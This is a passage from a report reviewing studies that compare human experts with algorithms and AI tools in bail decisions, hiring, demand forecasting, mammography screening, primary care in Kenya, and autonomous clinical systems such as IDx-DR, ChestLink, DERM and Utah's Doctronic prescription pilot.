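About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. Luck explained only part of the differences between judges. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and used the earlier half to predict how the judge would do in the later one. When they predicted that one judge would do one point worse than another, that judge did about 0.7 points worse on average.

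The researchers then divided the judges into those who very probably did worse than the algorithm and the rest. The first group had on average 3.5 points more misconduct than the algorithm, and the second had 1.5 points less.

The stronger and weaker judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and treated the facts it used in much the same way. Experience, gender, race, political party and legal training did not predict which judges did well. Former police officers were less likely to be among the stronger judges.

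What seems to have separated the groups was how they used information that the algorithm lacked:

- Weaker judges were less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact was a good predictor of misconduct.
- After a case in which police had arrested an unrelated defendant for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 points over their next four shifts. Stronger judges' rates barely changed.
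- In a survey, stronger judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, and weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

Stronger judges also used conditions such as drug treatment and supervision more often, while weaker judges relied more on cash bail. If those conditions prevent misconduct, some of the stronger judges' advantage may come from helping defendants rather than from predicting their behavior, and the study can't fully separate the two.

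The judges had little chance to learn anything new, because they generally decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant or the lawyers. Judges who question defendants might have more to add, or might just react to more irrelevant details.

Getting judges to follow algorithms more often may do little to reduce misconduct. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a reelection vote, the judges on the ballot were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct rates changed little.

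### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hiring also has a selective labels problem, since nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Managers saw the test's recommendations but could hire someone else.

Hoffman and colleagues mainly measured how long workers stayed, which matters in jobs with high turnover. In an earlier draft, they reported that testing increased this time by about 15%. Managers with the test therefore did better than managers without it, which is augmentation.

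The researchers compared managers who faced similar groups of applicants to find out whether overruling the test helped. Managers who overruled it more often hired worse workers on average. They should have hired better ones if they were overruling it because they had noticed something useful in interviews.

This is evidence that firms would gain from fewer overrides, but the study included no firm in which the test made every decision, and some overrides may have been good. The earlier draft concluded that managers made exceptions because they were biased, "not because they are better informed". The later version more cautiously attributes some exceptions to bias and mistakes and others to better information.

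The researchers also found no evidence that exceptions raised output per hour at the firms that recorded it. Such a gain could have been managers' reason for accepting shorter stays.

### Planners who adjust demand forecasts

Companies use software to forecast how much of each product they will sell, and staff often adjust the forecasts. Records of these adjustments largely avoid the selective labels problem because, as with hurricane forecasts, the outcome can be observed whatever anyone predicted. Researchers can therefore compare both the original and the adjusted forecast with actual sales. The main exception is a product that sells out, because the company can't see how many more customers wanted it.

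Planners can have information that the software lacks, such as that a big customer is about to place an order, much like the broken leg in Meehl's example. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined the public data from six earlier studies to test whether planners' adjustments to software forecasts improved accuracy. Fildes and Goodwin (2024) presented the results in a talk, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*. They reported that, in data covering around 147,000 forecasts, adjustments typically improved accuracy for only about half of products.

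Adjustments that lowered a forecast worked better than those that raised it. An earlier study by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found the same difference and suggested that planners were too optimistic. *Forecasting in supply chain companies* (2011) reports that most adjustments in four companies were small, and that the small ones often made forecasts worse, while large adjustments made for important reasons tended to help.

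This pattern makes sense if planners only occasionally have important private information but adjust forecasts all the time. A company could keep most of the benefit by asking for a specific reason before anyone changes a forecast. That would not solve the whole problem, because Fildes and Goodwin found that planners also used relevant information poorly.

### A trial in which the algorithm did not beat the judge

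The best evidence on the other side comes from a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there decided whether an arrested person had to deposit money to be released (cash bail) or could sign a promise to return (a signature bond). In a random half of cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which scores the risks that a person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turned the scores into a recommendation.

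Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 cases from the trial. They counted a decision as wrong if the judge required cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then got into trouble. Researchers can't directly observe the first kind of error, a false positive.

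Randomization can get around this problem. Suppose each half of the trial has 100 people, 75 of whom would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can observe that number, but it should be about the same in both halves. If judges give signature bonds to 60 of these people when they see the score and 57 when they don't, the score has prevented three needless demands for cash bail. That difference doesn't depend on the number nobody can observe.

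By this method, showing judges the PSA's recommendation did not significantly change their error rate.

The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results it could have had. The 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the counts for the 943 cases in which judges did not see the PSA:

| | PSA recommends signature bond | PSA recommends cash bail |
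|---|---|---|
| Judge gives signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge requires cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The outcomes of the 195 people in the top right are known, because the judge gave them signature bonds. Suppose three quarters of them committed no new crime. Following the PSA would then have added about 146 needless demands for cash bail. The outcomes of the 89 people in the bottom left are unknown, but even if none of them would have committed a new crime, following the PSA would have avoided only 89 such demands. It would therefore have produced more false positives than the judge under any assumption about the missing outcomes. The researchers' calculation is more elaborate, but relies on the same idea and reaches the same conclusion.

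The PSA produced more false positives than the judge and did not clearly make up for this by missing fewer new crimes. Llama 3, an open language model given the same facts as the PSA, also produced more false positives than the judge. This was a weak test of what language models can do, since Llama 3 is old and had only a short list of facts about each person.

### How far the trial contradicts the other studies

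The trial shows that an algorithm does not automatically outperform a judge, but its result depends partly on where the county set the cut-off. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of the cases in the table, while judges required it in 25%. A harsher rule will nearly always produce more false positives, even if it ranks people by risk just as well. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing judges and the algorithm at the same release rate.

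The result also depends on how bad each error is considered to be. For new crimes, Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge clearly better than the PSA only if needlessly requiring cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime. At the lower ratios they tested, neither the judge nor the PSA was clearly better, even when a missed crime counted 100 times as much as needless bail.

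These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers describe them as an illustration of their method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the trial's final report, which compared cases with and without the PSA. Judges' decisions moved modestly toward the PSA's recommendations, but 28% of people in the PSA group were accused of new crimes, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

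One likely reason is that the PSA was a poor guide to risk in Dane County. Defendants with high risk scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. The algorithm that Angelova and colleagues studied was also fairly weak, but the city had developed it using data on its own defendants. Dane County's judges may also have been better than most of the judges in that study.

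Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. When judges barely respond to the advice, a study of judges working with AI mostly measures the judges' own decisions.

### What the measured outcomes leave out

Bail studies usually measure new arrests, not new crimes. Police don't catch everyone, and they watch some neighborhoods more closely than others. An algorithm trained to predict arrests may therefore be less accurate at predicting crimes than these studies suggest.

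Angelova and colleagues also weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, and about 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Without this weighting, a judge who accepts more missed court dates to prevent a few assaults might wrongly look inaccurate.

They also compared how often judges released white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. About a third of judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer by this measure, so concern for racial fairness probably doesn't explain why the other judges were less accurate.

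Such checks are possible because the law gives bail judges in that city a narrow goal. Sentencing judges may also consider punishment and other aims, so departing from a prediction of future crime is not necessarily an error.

Correctly predicting who will get into trouble may do little to prevent it. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for anyone who would get into trouble on a signature bond, even if bail would not prevent it. Griffin and colleagues estimate that bail changed the behavior of only about 5% of people arrested in Dane County. By that estimate, a different bail decision would not have changed the outcome for the other 95%, whether a judge or an algorithm made it.

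## Studies of AI and clinicians with real patients

Studies with real patients can include information that written cases leave out, such as facts that come up only in conversation. Some also follow patients long enough to see whether they get better. But clinics rarely let an AI treat people alone, so most of these studies lack an AI-alone condition.

### Virtual urgent care

In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) scored an AI's advice and compared it with physicians' final decisions in 461 visits from June and July 2024. The visits took place at Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic in the US, where patients first spend around five minutes answering about 25 questions from the AI. The AI combines the answers with the patient's medical record, ranks the possible diagnoses, and suggests prescriptions,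 tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and decides what to do.

Expert physicians rated the AI's suggestions as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating physicians' decisions as optimal in 67.1%. They rated 2.8% of the AI's suggestions and 4.6% of the treating physicians' decisions as potentially harmful. They scored the two equally in about two thirds of visits, the AI higher in 20.8%, and the treating physician higher in 11.3%.

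Physicians skipped needed tests more often than the AI, such as a urine culture for someone with recurrent urinary infections. They also prescribed antibiotics for viral infections and failed to refer some patients for care in person. The AI sent some people to the emergency department unnecessarily. It couldn't see patients, and physicians corrected some of its diagnoses by looking at the patient on video. Physicians also handled it better when a patient's account changed between the chat and the visit.

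A person might be expected to add facts like these. In about 86% of visits, at least one of the AI and the clinician had an optimal plan, so a team that always chose the better plan would have beaten the AI alone by about nine percentage points.

The AI's ten-point lead could be too large. The visits favored the AI, because the researchers chose five groups of symptoms on which it had already proved accurate and left out 133 visits in which it had withheld its advice because it was unsure whether the patient needed emergency care. The raters also knew which plan came from the AI. K Health, which developed the AI, paid for the study, and its employees helped to extract and analyze the data and to rate the cases, though researchers outside the company designed the study and led the interpretation.

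The study is not a clear test of a human-AI team, because the physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's suggestions and nobody knows whether they read them. Caroline Goldzweig, one of the study's senior authors, called this its "major uncertainty" in ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care*. If most physicians read the suggestions, the teams did worse than the AI alone. If few did, the study mostly compares physicians with an AI, although the physicians still had a summary of the AI's interview. The study also had no group of physicians working without the AI, so it can't show whether the AI helped them.

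### Breast screening with independent readers

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram separately. If either flags it, radiologists discuss the images and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. This double reading raises cancer detection by 6% to 15% while keeping recalls low, according to *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*.

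An AI can replace one of two radiologists without advising the other. Older software, called computer-aided detection, instead marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to check. More than 83% of American facilities adopted it, but later studies cast doubt on whether it improved screening, and it significantly increased recalls in a British test.

The ScreenTrustCAD trial, which Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, tested AI as an independent reader at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing the others' assessments. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's findings available. The researchers could then work out what would have happened to the same women with different combinations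 of first readers.

| First readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Recalled without cancer | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 1,379 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 1,295 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 615 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 1,447 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with AI halved the number of first readings, found 4% more cancers (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%) and slightly reduced recalls. With AI as the only first reader, the hospital would have found about as many cancers as with two radiologists (from 7% fewer to 4% more) and recalled 47% fewer women.

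"AI alone" has a weaker meaning here than in most of the studies described earlier, because radiologists still discussed the 3,162 women whom the AI flagged and decided not to recall 2,301 of them. If every flag had led to a recall, the AI would have recalled nearly twice as many women as the two radiologists did. A higher cut-off would have reduced that number but missed some cancers. The AI reads every mammogram and people judge the 6% that it flags as suspicious, which is a form of role separation.

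This also helps explain why Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2024) are less optimistic in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*. They write that AI readers compare well with individual radiologists but can't match screening systems that use several readers. In Stockholm, two radiologists were available to remove the AI's false alarms.

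The team of one radiologist and AI found 15 more cancers than the AI as sole first reader, but it also recalled 695 more women, or about 46 for each extra cancer. Adding a reader could not have reduced the number of cancers found, because a flag from either reader was enough to start a discussion. The extra cancers alone are therefore weak evidence of complementarity. With a lower cut-off, the AI might have found some of the same cancers with fewer recalls, but the trial tested only one cut-off.

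### Why independent reading can help when advice does not

Suppose 60 women have cancer and two readers each flag 70% of the cancers. One reader alone finds 42. If the two readers' errors are independent, both miss 9% of the cancers (0.3 × 0.3), so together they find about 55. If they make exactly the same errors, together they still find 42.

Advice tends to make human and AI errors more alike, as when radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment moved their estimates toward the AI's. Independent reading prevents this at the first stage. Every disagreement then goes to a discussion, so one radiologist can't dismiss a correct AI flag without anyone else looking at it.

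In the example, adding a second independent reader raises the number of healthy women flagged by mistake from 497 to 969. Requiring both readers to agree would remove nearly all of these false alarms, but the pair would then find only about 29 cancers, fewer than one reader alone. The discussion is meant to remove the false alarms without losing the cancers. In ScreenTrustCAD, replacing a radiologist with AI raised the number of flagged women by 21%, but recalls fell by 4%.

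Higher sensitivity is less useful without a good way to remove false alarms. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation in Low-Dose CT Screening* (2026) describes a randomized trial of chest scans in people without symptoms. With AI assistance, radiologists found nodules in 52.9% of people, compared with 32.6% without it, and recommended more follow-up scans. Neither group had any lung cancers during the reported follow-up, so the extra findings had not yet helped anyone. The trial compared assisted with unassisted reading and gave no result for AI alone.

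The people who settle disagreements can also make mistakes. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, examined what happened after different readers flagged a mammogram:

| Flagged by | Women flagged | Share recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 19 | 22% |
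| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 57.2% | 9 | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 61 | 25% |

Radiologists were much less likely to recall a woman whom only the AI had flagged, although such women turned out to have cancer more often. This suggests that they gave the AI's flags too little weight. It isn't conclusive, because they may have been good at picking out the few AI flags that mattered. The researchers plan to check whether the women they dismissed later developed cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*

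The last two rows show that a second opinion from a similar reader can add little. The hospital found cancer in about 1 in 70 women whose mammograms were flagged by both radiologists but not the AI, and in about 1 in 10 women whose mammograms were flagged by the AI and one radiologist. Part of the difference may be because the AI was the better reader, but it also fits the finding that people's errors resemble other people's errors more than an AI's.

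A cut-off score chosen on old images may also fail on new ones. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's AI detected 54.1% of cancers on past British mammograms, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, and cleared slightly fewer healthy women (94.3% versus 95.2%). When the researchers ran the AI on new mammograms at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, its scores had shifted so much that the researchers had to reset the cut-off.

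### The MASAI trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, two radiologists read the 7% of mammograms with the highest risk score, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest.

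Radiologists could see the AI's risk score from the start, so their readings were not independent of the AI. After reading the images, they turned on marks that showed where the AI suspected cancer. They also had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the trial's main outcome, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The table combines the results, with interval-cancer counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

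| | Double reading without AI | AI-supported screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Women recalled | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| False positives | 765 | 772 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. This is good evidence that AI can improve a screening program while saving radiologists' time.

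The evidence on interval cancers is weaker than the 12% reduction in ecancer's report suggests, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse. The results met that standard but did not show that AI-supported screening was better.

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have taken more than two years to cause symptoms, in which case finding them early could still help. Others might never have caused harm, and some of the difference could be chance. The same uncertainty affects sensitivity, which Gommers and colleagues calculated as the share of known cancers that screening found. It rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but finding harmless cancers raises it too. Most of the extra cancers were small and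 invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest grade of the most common non-invasive type. Later screening rounds should show whether the AI group has fewer advanced cancers.

Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", since at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. That is correct, but the trial also provides no evidence against replacing them, because it had no AI-alone condition.

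### The PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the German PRAIM study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Radiologists chose whether to use AI. The AI tagged about 57% of mammograms as normal. If a radiologist called a mammogram normal but the AI found it highly suspicious, a "safety net" feature showed the radiologist where to look again.

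Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. These figures are statistically adjusted because some radiologists preferred to use the AI software for mammograms it had already tagged as normal. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and recalls were higher with AI, at 44.5 versus 38.4. The researchers tested the adjustment in several ways and got similar results, but MASAI's random assignment is more convincing than an adjustment.

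PRAIM had no AI-alone condition, but its records show what each side contributed when they disagreed:

- The safety net led radiologists to recall 541 women whom they had at first considered healthy, and 204 of them had cancer.
- Radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer.

The radiologists' disagreements with the AI led to about 95 recalls for each cancer found, compared with fewer than three for the safety net. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7% less reading to do.

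That calculation may understate what radiologists can add, because seeing a "normal" tag could make them less careful. When neither radiologist used the AI software, they found 25 cancers in 107,164 mammograms that the AI had classed as normal. With the software, they found 20 in 154,891, or about half the rate. The cancer counts are small, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Radiologists rejected just over half of the safety-net alerts they saw, and only longer follow-up can show how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer.

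### An AI safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI to check its clinicians' notes during visits. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, called AI Consult, which used GPT-4o. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem and a yellow one for a moderate concern. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it before continuing but can reject the advice.

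An earlier version ran only when clinicians clicked a button. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The newer version runs automatically, much like the trial software that analyzed a case as soon as a physician pasted it in.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without the AI tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits with the tool. Some of this improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care, since the tool also prompted clinicians to record more. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

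*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of the tool's effect on patients, run from April to July 2025. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare that a trial of this size could easily have missed a useful benefit.

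Experts again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better with AI. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls this an improvement in decisions. But the trial found no clear difference in antibiotic or malaria prescriptions, or in the treatment of high blood pressure, so there is stronger evidence that AI improved clinicians' written notes and plans than that it improved the treatment they gave.

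In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified only 28.4% of the time. Physicians similarly left AMIE's correct diagnoses off their lists, although a clinical officer in this trial may have had reasons the experts couldn't see, such as what the patient could afford.

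Neither Kenyan study had an AI-alone condition, so they can't show whether following every alert would have led to better care. Such a condition would be hard to create, because the AI depends on what clinicians notice and write down. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have missed a possible heart defect in an infant, which a specialist then confirmed. But the sign of the defect was a whooshing sound she heard through her stethoscope, which software that reads only notes could not have detected by itself.

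## Clinical AI that reports results without clinician review

A few clinical AI systems act alone, each on one narrow task. "Without review" means that the result takes effect before any clinician has looked at that case. People still choose which patients the system sees, take the pictures and treat whatever it finds. What the result does also varies:

| System | Result that takes effect without review | What still goes to a person |
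|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR (US) | Refers a patient with diabetes to an eye specialist, or tells them to return in a year | Positive results, and eyes it could not grade |
| ChestLink (EU) | Reports a chest X-ray as normal | Every X-ray that might show something |
| DERM (UK) | Discharges a patient from the urgent skin cancer pathway | Suspicious lesions, and kinds it may not assess |
| Doctronic (Utah) | Renews an existing prescription, once its pilot passes the first phase | Requests that are unclear or risky |

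For the first three systems, the most dangerous mistake is a false negative, because nobody looks at the case again. A false positive usually leads to an unnecessary appointment.

### An eye examination in a primary care office

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. Early treatment can prevent blindness, but the disease often causes no symptoms at first, and many patients skip their yearly eye examination. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets a primary care office do the examination itself. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized. Scotland's screening program had already used software to clear healthy eyes for several years, so IDx-DR was not the first in the world.

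A staff member with a few hours' training takes two photographs of each eye, one centered on the optic nerve and one on the macula, the area responsible for sharp vision. The software checks their quality, and the staff member retakes any that are too blurred or dark. If that fails, the staff member widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries again. The software then looks for signs of retinopathy, such as tiny hemorrhages, and gives one of two results. Patients with more than mild retinopathy get a referral to an eye specialist, and the others get advice to come back in 12 months. Patients whose photographs are still too poor to grade get no result and also need to see a specialist.

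In 2018, Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues published the trial behind the authorization. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Specialist photographers also took wider images and three-dimensional scans of each retina, and experts at a reading center in Wisconsin graded them to provide the reference standard. These grades were available for 852 people, and IDx-DR gave a result for 819 of them (96%).

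| | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR positive | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR negative | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity was 89.5%. The published figures of 87.2% and 90.7% include an adjustment for how the trial recruited participants. About 4% of people with a negative result had disease that required a specialist.

The trial shows that IDx-DR agrees well with a demanding standard. But it had no condition in which doctors examined the same patients or reviewed the AI's results, so it can't show whether a doctor's review would have made those results better or worse.

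Later trials suggest that the main benefit is convenience. In a trial published in 2024, Risa Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes to either an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic or an ordinary referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed an exam within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. Of those with a positive AI result, 64% later saw an eye doctor.

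The number of patients examined can matter more than a large difference in accuracy. Suppose 100 patients have retinopathy. An AI with 87% sensitivity that examines all of them finds 87, and if 64% of those follow up, about 56 reach a specialist. An eye doctor who misses no cases but sees only 22% of the patients finds 22.

In a trial in Bangladesh that Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2023, specialists saw about 40% more patients per hour when an AI had examined the patients' eyes first. The trial did not measure whether patients kept more of their sight.

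### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022. It writes a final report only when it is highly confident that a chest X-ray is normal, and leaves every other X-ray to a radiologist. A hospital starts by running it on past images to see how many it could report. Radiologists then check its reports on new patients before the hospital releases any without review.

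In a study published in 2023, Louis Plesner and colleagues independently tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists provided the reference standard.

| | ChestLink | Radiologists' original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays recognized | 99.1% (1,090 of 1,100) | 72.3% (779 of 1,078) |
| Critical abnormalities recognized | 99.8% (616 of 617) | 93.5% (558 of 597) |

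The radiologists' figures probably understate their performance, because a radiologist may reasonably leave a trivial or long-standing finding out of a report. Such omissions are less likely to explain the difference for critical abnormalities.

ChestLink achieved this sensitivity by calling very few X-rays normal. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or about 8% of all the X-rays in the study. It also cleared ten abnormal ones, so about 1 in 13 of the reports that would have gone out unreviewed were wrong. Only one of the ten missed a critical finding. The error rate was this high despite 99% sensitivity because nearly three quarters of the patients had an abnormal X-ray. In a clinic with healthier patients, ChestLink could clear a larger share of X-rays, and a smaller share of its unreviewed reports would be wrong.

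The cautious threshold also matters because an AI's misses can be more serious than a radiologist's. In 2024 the same Danish group tested a different company's software and found that when they set it to be as sensitive as radiologists' reports, a larger share of its misses were serious. An AI that reports alone may therefore need to miss fewer abnormalities than a radiologist to cause no more harm.

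### Skin lesions in the British cancer pathway

British family doctors refer patients with a suspicious mole or other lesion to an urgent pathway, where most turn out not to have cancer. DERM, an AI system made by Skin Analytics, assesses these lesions from close-up photographs taken by trained staff with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. If DERM classifies all of a patient's lesions as benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the pathway without a dermatologist's assessment. DERM refers suspicious lesions to a dermatologist. Staff don't use it for lesions in some places, such as on the genitals or under a nail.

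Hospitals generally began with a "second read", in which a dermatologist checked the photographs of lesions that DERM had classified as benign. Some later dropped this step. In May 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on what to use, conditionally recommended DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. NICE estimated that DERM could roughly halve the number of these patients whom dermatologists need to see. It also wanted better evidence for people with black or brown skin, who were rare in the studies. Also in 2025, DERM received European certification in the highest risk class.

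The accuracy of the discharges is hard to measure. Doctors rarely take a biopsy of a lesion that looks benign, so a missed melanoma may be discovered only if the patient returns. A second read doesn't fully solve this, since a dermatologist looking at the same photograph can make the same mistake. The bail studies have a similar problem with selective labels. The best remedy is to search cancer registries years later for the patients DERM discharged.

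### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further by letting an AI take part in treatment. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign an agreement that suspends a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In October 2025 it signed one with Doctronic, a startup whose chatbot answers health questions, and the service opened to patients in January 2026.

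The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), sets out the steps for renewing a prescription. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic checks a national prescription database for a more recent dose or schedule. It then asks the patient how well the drug is working and whether they have had side effects, and asks about other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If everything fits the guidelines, it can send the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

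Doctronic passes a renewal request to a physician if the information conflicts, the case is complex or the patient may be having a complication. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that the renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a physician.

The original list had 192 drugs. Most are common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, allergies and depression, but the list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. A mistake with either drug can cause a hemorrhage or a stroke. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

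Under the contract, physicians would review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reached the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterward. They would then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state later made the first phase stricter. Each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can move to the second phase, and the state must approve the move.

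### The early results

The state's figures after five months appear in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed 28% to a physician. Per 100 requests, this works out as follows:

| Doctronic's decision | Physician agreed | Physician did not |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | 66 | 6 wanted more information, such as a laboratory result |
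| Pass to a physician (28) | 19 | 9 thought this overcautious |

Without review, about 6 of every 100 requests would have gone to the pharmacy when a physician would have wanted more information first. Those six patients would not necessarily have come to harm. According to an earlier status report from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic had rated the disagreements up to then, in its own analyses, as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence of benefit.

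Physicians used the information Doctronic had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If Doctronic failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer would often have no way to know about it. In the Oxford trial, chatbots lost much of their accuracy because people left out important facts. A review based on the same conversation the AI had with the patient is a weak test for such omissions.

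Physicians were still reviewing every recommendation when Utah collected these results from the pilot, so the results can't show how the AI performs without review. Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, nonetheless called Utah the first state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor.

John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without physician oversight put patients at risk. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. They asked the state to suspend the pilot, complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only afterward. They argued that a prescription renewal is a chance to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for new drug interactions. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL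 and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

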